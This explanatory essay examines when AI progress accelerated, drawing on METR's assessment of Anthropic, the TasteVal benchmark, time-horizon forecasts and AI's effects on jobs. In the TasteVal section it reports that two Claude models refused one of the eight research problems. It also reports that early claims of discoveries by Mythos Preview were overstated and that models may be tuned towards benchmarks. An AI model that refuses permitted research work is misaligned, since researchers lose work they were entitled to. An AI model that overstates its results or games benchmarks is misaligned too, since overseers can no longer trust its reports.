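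### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The table gives the estimates behind this judgement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

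| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7-fold |
| Models from all developers | 1.4-fold |

The main interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no speed-up, but it accounts only for noise within one method of analysis. Other methods lower the estimate almost to 1.

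The unreleased models are evidence against the objection that the speed-up depends entirely on Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three internal models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi argues that a single step no longer explains the data once these models are included. They also raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a one-off jump would have lowered it as new models returned to the old pace.

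The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case its speed-up is partly an illusion. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the whole speed-up is 1.9-fold, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. AI gave most of this help as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change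 soon.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but outsiders largely have to trust METR on the explanation.

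### Can AI choose the right experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an independent test published in the same season, more directly addresses whether AI is becoming useful for AI research. It measures "experimental research taste", meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It has eight unpublished AI research problems, though Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 worked on only seven because they refused one. Each model could only propose experiments, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A run ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time.

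The researchers gave the same problems, with the same coding assistant, to 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is:

M = computing hours the expert needs to reach a score / computing hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier M is 2, so the model's judgement gives the same speed-up as a chip twice as fast. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

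Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a range of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Growth therefore rose from about 1.8-fold to 16-fold a year.

However, when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same runs, ignoring computing time, they found no speed-up. Scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

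The two measures can differ because the last improvements in a long run are usually the slowest. Suppose scores grow with the fifth root of computing time. A model that scores 15% higher than the expert at every moment will then reach the expert's final score in about half the time, because 1.15⁵ is about 2. But if that relationship held at every level of skill, both measures would have changed pace together, so newer models must be reaching good scores much sooner without finishing correspondingly further ahead.

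The compute multiplier is relevant to whether AI can speed up research, because a laboratory short of chips benefits when its AI wastes fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence that AI's research ability in general began to improve faster in December 2025. The problems were also easy to score and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to date the onset to late 2025 or 2026 is that AI may have begun to speed up its own development. People drove the earlier speed-ups with bigger budgets, better chips and new training methods. If AI now does a substantial part of the research, each better model helps to build the next one sooner, so the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. This feedback would matter even if the rate of progress had changed little so far, because two companies improving at the same speed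 today could have very different prospects if only one of them had it.

Anthropic uses a similar criterion in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not met this standard. The staff responsible for the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Several early reports of major discoveries by the model also turned out to be overstated, sometimes because the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

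By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

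### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because AI improves through both training compute and better methods. Let c be the yearly growth due to compute and s the growth due to methods, both on a log scale. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must contribute 2(c + s) − c to double the total, which is 2 + c/s times their old contribution. Cotra puts this factor at around 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

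Progress in methods depends on researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of the required speed-up in methods, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Cotra rounds this up to about 10-fold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The result is sensitive to the assumed contributions of compute and methods to overall progress. If compute contributes twice as much as methods, roughly the share that Epoch AI has estimated, methods must improve 4 times as fast, which requires a 16-fold increase in labour.

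Anthropic's estimate in April was higher still. Its technical staff had reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. By October, staff using the best internal model reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls, which would be enough to double progress on Cotra's main estimate but far too little on Anthropic's April estimate.

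METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a gain on one person's tasks is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes even the fourfold figure, at least if it means that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa's figure is far below tenfold, but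 it is a minimum and predates the models that Anthropic was using in October. The public numbers neither establish nor rule out METR's explanation.

### Davidson's definition of takeoff

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for Open Philanthropy, defines it as the period from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when it could perform all of them. He also considers a version that starts when AI could perform 20% of the tasks in AI research.

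Takeoff in this sense starts when a threshold is crossed. That could happen without any visible change in the trend, for instance if AI's help only made up for ideas becoming harder to find. A steeper trend would not prove that the threshold had been crossed, since people rather than AI might have caused it.

Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. If Davidson's guesses are right, Anthropic has passed his starting line for AI research. But nobody has measured the share of research that AI could perform there, and inferring it from the speed-up would be circular. His starting line for the whole economy is a much broader test, and Anthropic's internal data provide little evidence about it.

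### A second speed-up, or the first one arriving late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a serious alternative to METR's explanation. It points out that the 2024 speed-up in the best ECI scores came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same amount, allowing Anthropic to catch up and take the lead. If AI-assisted research had doubled the pace again, the best scores overall should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

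On this view, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and METR measured the delayed effect. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers fits this account well. METR's warning that Anthropic's rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low also fits, because a low earlier rate would make the later one look fast by comparison.

The two explanations are partly compatible. METR agrees that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and claims only that AI is the main reason for the faster pace a year later. Its reasons are in the redacted material. New training methods could have started the speed-up, and AI assistance could have sustained it after the first large gains from those methods ran out. Other companies, such as OpenAI, offer a better test. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reasoning models, so if its progress speeds up again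 as its staff rely more on AI, delayed adoption of reasoning models cannot explain it.

Benchmark tuning could also have inflated the AECI, since Anthropic chose the tests in it and a company may train its models towards the tests it watches. But nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's late-2025 break in the ordinary ECI too, so the break does not depend on Anthropic's private tests. Training aimed at public benchmarks could still have inflated both indices.

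Even accurate benchmark scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends predict. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This does not contradict METR's finding, which covers only well-specified tasks, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, the gap makes it harder to treat a doubling on the AECI as a doubling in useful ability.

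A year is also a short time to establish a new trend. Anthropic adapted the method of Ho and colleagues, which found false speed-ups in 38% of their artificial histories. The agreement between Anthropic's public and unreleased models makes pure chance less likely here, but all of these models come from one company and share many methods.

### Famous proofs and steady progress

In October and November 2026, AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. The Quantum Insider reports that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model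 proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

These are threshold events, and a cluster of them does not show that AI began to improve faster that autumn. While a problem remains unsolved, observers cannot tell how close AI is to solving it. Suppose that AI improves at a steady pace and that 100 famous problems differ in difficulty, with most near the middle of the range. The times at which AI becomes able to solve them follow a normal distribution, with a mean at the end of year 10 and a standard deviation of one year.

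| Year | Problems solved during the year | Total solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 34 | 50 |
| 11 | 34 | 84 |
| 12 | 14 | 98 |

The number of problems solved each year rises from 2 to 34 within two years and later falls, although the rate of improvement never changes. Someone who watched only the solved problems would think that progress had sped up sharply and then slowed.

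Progress on a problem can stop because the problem has been solved, as with matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω operations, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent ω from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI published a faster method in October, and Andreas Maier describes its 24 November proof that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A chart of the best known exponent would drop suddenly in 2026 and then stay flat because the exponent can't go any lower, so the flat line wouldn't show whether AI was still improving.

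Some of the clustering comes from publication dates. OpenAI released the matrix result on the same day as a full answer to how fast the Fourier transform can be computed in a standard model, an efficient algorithm for linear programming of a kind researchers had long sought, and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. OpenAI chose the shared date, and the discoveries may have come weeks apart.

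The change in programming in late 2025, which Willison described as crossing an invisible line, was of the same kind. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to AI agents in December.

Proofs could still measure the rate of progress if researchers chose a long list of problems in advance, estimated their difficulty and gave each new model the same budget to attempt them. The results of autumn 2026 did not come from such a test. They are strong evidence of how capable AI had become by then, and anyone who dates the onset of powerful AI by its first major contributions to mathematics has good reason to choose 2026. But they don't show whether progress sped up in 2024, in late 2025 or not at all.

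## How does the starting date change forecasts of AI ability?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster has to decide how far back the data should go. Someone who thinks the trend has been steady since before GPT-3 will use the whole record, while someone who thinks the pace changed in 2024 will leave out everything earlier. With METR's time-horizon data, this choice moves the forecast date of one milestone by almost a year and a half.

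### From five hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and had a time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's expanded set of tasks. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 167 hours (10,020 minutes), which METR counts as a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 4.97

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait. For the trend since 2019, METR's doubling time of 196.5 days gives a wait of 976 days, which ends in July 2028. The table shows the same calculation for METR's two shorter periods, along with each trend's prediction for 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

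| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Horizon on 7 April 2026 | Date of a 16-hour horizon | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 8.6 hours | October 2026 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 10.8 hours | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 15.2 hours | April 2026 | February 2027 |

Starting in 2020 instead of 2019 makes little difference. A straight line from METR's original estimate for GPT-3 to Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 181 days and reaches a working month in May 2028, about 11 weeks earlier than the trend since 2019 does. The forecast changes much more if the forecaster believes the trend broke later.

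The starting level is uncertain too. METR gives a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. On the trend since 2019, starting from the low end delays the forecast date for reaching a working month by six months, and starting from the high end brings it forward by nearly eight. On the trend since 2024, these shifts are less than half as large, because each doubling takes less than half as long.

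The calculation also assumes that Opus 4.5's lead over the long-run trend will last. The straight line through METR's original estimates up to o3 gives a time horizon of only about two hours on the day Opus 4.5 came out. Extrapolating from that line, which treats the lead as temporary, moves the forecast date for a working-month horizon from July 2028 to July 2029. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says its original extrapolation gave 2030.

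### Testing the three trends

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, three times that of Opus 4.5. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, and even the fastest of the three trends would not have reached 16 hours until 13 April, six days after the announcement. On the central estimate, the trend since 2024 predicted the result best by a wide margin.

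However, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, wide enough to include all three predictions. Growth from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to the bottom of the interval implies a doubling time of 199 days, almost exactly the long-run rate, while growth to the top implies a doubling time of 40 days. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

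Estimates in this range also depend heavily on how METR analyses its results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance than the model really achieved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available cut the same model's horizon to about 7 hours. Errors in the human times may also inflate the longest horizons, and METR roughly guesses that correcting them would lower the newest estimates by about 30%. Lowering the starting level by that much would delay the working month by between six weeks and just over three months, depending on the trend.

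METR had also corrected a mistake in its method that month, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. The correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 293, which delays each of the three forecasts by less than four weeks. But METR calculated the doubling times in the table before the correction, so it probably slightly overestimated the recent growth rate.

Mythos Preview may be an unusually favourable test of the fast trend. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its score might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. METR's page lists no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, or for GPT-5.5.

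METR's tasks can no longer measure the newest models well, so a more recent check has to be indirect. METR's latest capability update, published on 20 November 2026, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Todd has estimated the newest models' time horizons from their scores on Anthropic's index, and Naam reports the result as 30 to 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three trends predict about 19, 36 and 90 hours for late November 2026, so the estimate matches the middle trend. It assumes that the old relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds for these models.

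No task in METR's set takes a person more than 30 hours, so the set cannot confirm that a model has reached a 167-hour horizon. METR adds in its January note that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves other people. If a model reached that horizon on new tasks, the date would depend partly on the tasks chosen.

Naam objects that the milestone would mean little even then. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart at the same success rate give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, the same number that separates Opus 4.5 from tasks that take a working month. The gap is also growing, so a forecaster cannot account for it by adding a fixed delay to the dates in the table.

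### Why not use all the data, or only the newest?

A long record gives a more precise slope. If models come out at a steady rate and their errors are independent, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many models and they cover half the time. The long record is also robust to bad estimates for individual models. According to METR's January note, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the overall slope.

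But this precision is useful only if the rate stayed the same. If growth sped up in 2024, the trend since 2019 averages a slow period and a fast one and may describe neither. Its margin of error does not account for a change in rate. On METR's original tasks, the 95% interval for the long-run doubling time is 162 to 223 days, which puts the working-month milestone between February and December 2028. Both of the shorter periods give dates earlier than this range.

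A forecast based only on recent data can capture the new rate of progress, but one unusual model can change it a great deal. METR's expanded data include only 11 models that set a record when they came out, and fewer still since 2024. Within METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023, the forecast date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a working month ranges from May 2027 to February 2028.

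Estimates of the recent rate have also changed from one forecast to the next. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments for much faster growth, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Five months later, METR estimated the doubling time for the whole period since 2024 at 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the expanded ones.

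*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a period of only a couple of months and converts Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up at Mythos Preview into a doubling time of 0.7 to 1.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, it would have passed five years of full-time work by the end of 2026. The blogger who made the calculation thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier and did not expect this to happen. METR's measurement supports that caution, since 87 hours is well above the top of its interval.

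Adopting the recent rate can move a forecast by years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They were forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The shorter doubling times explain only part of the change. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new rate.

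### The case for a slowdown

The trend since 2024 may depend on companies devoting a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning. The larger that share gets, the less room they have to increase it, which is one argument against extrapolating the trend.

By Epoch AI's estimates, a company that divided its training compute as OpenAI did for o3 could still increase the share for reinforcement learning 11-fold by devoting all its training compute to it. A company that split its compute equally between reinforcement learning and other training, as xAI apparently did for Grok 4, could only double that share.

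The date of the slowdown matters as much as whether it happens. Under the table's assumptions, horizons grow at the fast rate from Opus 4.5 until the slowdown, then double every 196.5 days, the long-run rate. A working year is 12 working months, or 2,004 hours.

| Return to the long-run rate | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | June 2028 | May 2030 |
| July 2026 | November 2027 | October 2029 |
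| January 2027 | March 2027 | February 2029 |
| Never | February 2027 | December 2027 |

A slowdown at the start of 2027 would barely delay the working-month milestone, because the fast trend would already have brought models most of the way there, but it would delay the working-year milestone by 14 months. Even a temporary boost brings later milestones forward, because models keep the lead they gained during it.

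The argument assumes that reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, that its returns depend mainly on compute, and that nothing replaces it. The first assumption is plausible, but there is little sign so far of the predicted slowdown. The horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, though imprecise, suggest that growth was still fast in the spring after Grok 4's July 2025 release. Other companies may have had more room to expand than xAI did, which would delay the slowdown without refuting the argument.

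In its investigation at Anthropic, METR looked for other limits and, as quoted by Zvi, found no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress in the following 12 months. METR was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

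### The case for compounding

Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation of November 2026 points in the opposite direction. If AI is the main reason Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, progress may still become much faster. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

A simplified calculation, which is not Cotra's own model, shows why the answer could be so soon. Suppose that AI now makes a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, every six months. Suppose also that each such year of progress multiplies the pace by m. The next one takes 6/m months, the one after that 6/m² months, and so on. If m is greater than 1, even an endless series of these steps takes a finite time:

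T = 6 + 6/m + 6/m² + … = 6m / (m − 1) months

The total is 12 months if m is 2 and 36 months if m is 1.2. If m is 1, progress stays twice as fast as before without accelerating further. Infinite progress in a finite time is impossible in practice, so the formula only shows how soon the pace would become extreme if nothing else limited it.

The forecast depends on m, which nobody has measured. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, so it does not show how much the pace rose during that year. A forecaster can accept that progress has doubled in speed and still think m is close to 1.

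Cotra's argument includes a reason why m might be low. Because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, AI's help must keep increasing just to hold progress at double the old pace. For progress to compound, that help must increase even faster. Cotra expects better models to provide it, but the supply of compute for experiments may not keep up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she agrees that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

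*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when an AI researcher will be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing research directions, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. The full model, in which automation speeds up progress, gave a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up. Faster progress from automation does not explain the whole difference, because those histories also tended to start with more skilled AI. Both forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development.

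The forecasters adjusted their model to account for an acceleration it had not predicted. Three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The forecasters concluded that they had been too conservative, which is reasonable if METR is right about how much of the speed-up AI caused. But the new date still relies on this model, and they had not reached a firm view about what was wrong with it.

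Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes their finding that each unit of progress has been costing more, which suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Naam adds that their analysis attributes much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but training compute is only one kind of spending. The economists' analysis does not determine how much of the remaining acceleration came from AI.

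Time horizons might also grow faster than exponentially because an AI that could do everything people can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. To get there in a finite time, the doublings would eventually have to come closer together. Even a small change in their spacing affects when distant milestones are forecast to arrive. If the doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year in January 2028. If each later doubling takes 10% longer instead, the date is May 2030.

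METR's January note says that changing the equivalent setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for other ways to forecast the date, such as using how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns.

### Averaging over the break dates

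A forecaster who isn't sure when the trend changed can give each possible date a weight and combine the forecasts. The combined forecast has two sources of variance:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between their means

For the trend since 2023, METR's intervals for the doubling time and for Opus 4.5's horizon together give a standard deviation of about 100 days in the date of a working month, if their errors are independent. Suppose the other two trends have the same uncertainty and all three are equally likely. Their average waits are 976, 650 and 440 days, which have a standard deviation of 221 days. The combined standard deviation is:

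√(100² + 221²) ≈ 242 days

The mean forecast is October 2027. The combination has a 90% range of two years, from October 2026 to November 2028, compared with about 11 months for the trend since 2023 alone. Most of the combination's uncertainty comes from the choice of starting date.

New measurements should change the weights. If we allow for the errors in the estimated horizons of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the Mythos result would reduce the weight on the trend since 2019 from a third to about 20% and raise the weight on the trend since 2024 to about 45%. The mean forecast would become earlier, moving to August 2027, but the standard deviation would fall only to about 225 days. These calculations still assume that one of the three rates will continue unchanged, so they leave out the slowdown and the compounding.

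## How does the starting date change forecasts for work and the economy?

AI can affect jobs and output only once people use it, or at least expect to. Economic forecasts therefore depend more on when AI use began to grow quickly than on when its abilities did. Many economists use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as their starting date.

### The case for November 2022

GPT-3 became available in June 2020, but mainly to programmers, through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT later let anyone type a question in ordinary language on a website and get a free answer. By December 2024, it had more than 300 million weekly users, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024).

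*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 as a break in public awareness and consumer use, since the models had already been improving. Public awareness can affect jobs by itself, because employers hire with the next few years in mind. A manager who read about ChatGPT in early 2023 might have left a junior post empty before anyone in the company had used it. The evidence for this is thin, though. The paper cites an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could automate raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match.

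Most businesses also needed more than a public website. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered companies data protection, came out only in August 2023. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in production within six months. The economists also date OpenAI's API to March 2023, which is when it added ChatGPT's model. OpenAI had opened the API for GPT-3 almost three years earlier, but few companies had built anything on GPT-3 that could replace staff. For effects on business, a start in 2023 or 2024 is therefore at least as easy to defend as 2022.

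### Adoption counted from GPT-3

Bick and colleagues compare generative AI with older technologies by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a short version of the study, starts the count for personal computers with the IBM PC in August 1981. The count for the internet starts in April 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic, and the count for generative AI starts with ChatGPT.

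In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and the personal computer about twelve. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a newer data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives a higher figure of 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024 and shows it rising to 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026.

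The table repeats the comparison using GPT-3's API as the starting point for generative AI. The internet figures come from the World Bank's *Internet users for the United States*. Each is for the year when the internet was as old as generative AI was at the time of the survey.

| | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans using generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Years since ChatGPT | 1.7 | 3.5 |
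| Internet use at that age | 22% (1997) | 30% (1998) |
| Years since GPT-3's API | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Internet use at that age | 36% (1999) | 49% (2001) |

If we date generative AI from ChatGPT, it is about twice as widespread as the internet was at the same age, with a lead of 32 percentage points in spring 2026. Dating it from GPT-3 instead reduces the lead to 13 points. Even that may be too large, because the internet figures include small children and the very old. The 2024 lead, also counted from GPT-3, would have been less than four points using the survey's first estimate of adoption, 39.4%.

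Counting from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT could reverse the finding that workers adopted generative AI faster than computers. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, compared with 25% who used computers in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. AI was slightly ahead if the count starts with ChatGPT, but if it starts with GPT-3, the right comparison is with late 1985, when more workers had computers than in 1984. An earlier draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described adoption at work as equally fast for AI and the computer. The 2026 published version describes it as faster for AI, but it also counts from ChatGPT.

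Still, ChatGPT is the fairer starting point for this comparison, because the other technologies are also given late starting dates. Personal computers existed before the IBM PC, and the network that became the internet dates from 1969. If we count AI from an earlier product for programmers, we should count the others from their early versions too, and their adoption then looks slower as well. Otherwise, the gap in adoption speed mostly reflects the different dating rules.

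Neither count measures how much people use AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that among people who use AI, nearly 90% do so every week but only a quarter do so every day. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, so most used weaker models than the best available.

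### A 19% gap for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has affected hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and compares each group's employment with its level in November 2022.

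Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

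The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. Young workers' pay hardly changed. To look for a link with AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

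Choosing November 2022 as the starting date greatly affects the numbers. In a sample going back to 2018, the most exposed jobs for young workers boomed during the pandemic relative to the least exposed ones, then declined.

| Starting point | Change by June 2026, most exposed jobs relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Average of 2018 and 2019 | about −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | about −30 points |
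| November 2022 | about −18 points |

A researcher who dated AI's effects from GPT-3 rather than ChatGPT would start at the peak of the pandemic boom and find a decline two-thirds larger. Most of the extra 12-point decline occurred in the two years before ChatGPT's release, and few people would attribute it to GPT-3.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the 2022 date. Exposed jobs lost about 12 points in the two and a half years before ChatGPT came out and about 18 in the three and a half years after it, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods, so on these averages the decline did not speed up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped at the old level, which exposed jobs had reached by late 2022. The decline instead continued for more than three years, so something other than the end of the pandemic boom was driving it by then.

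### Did hiring weaken before ChatGPT?

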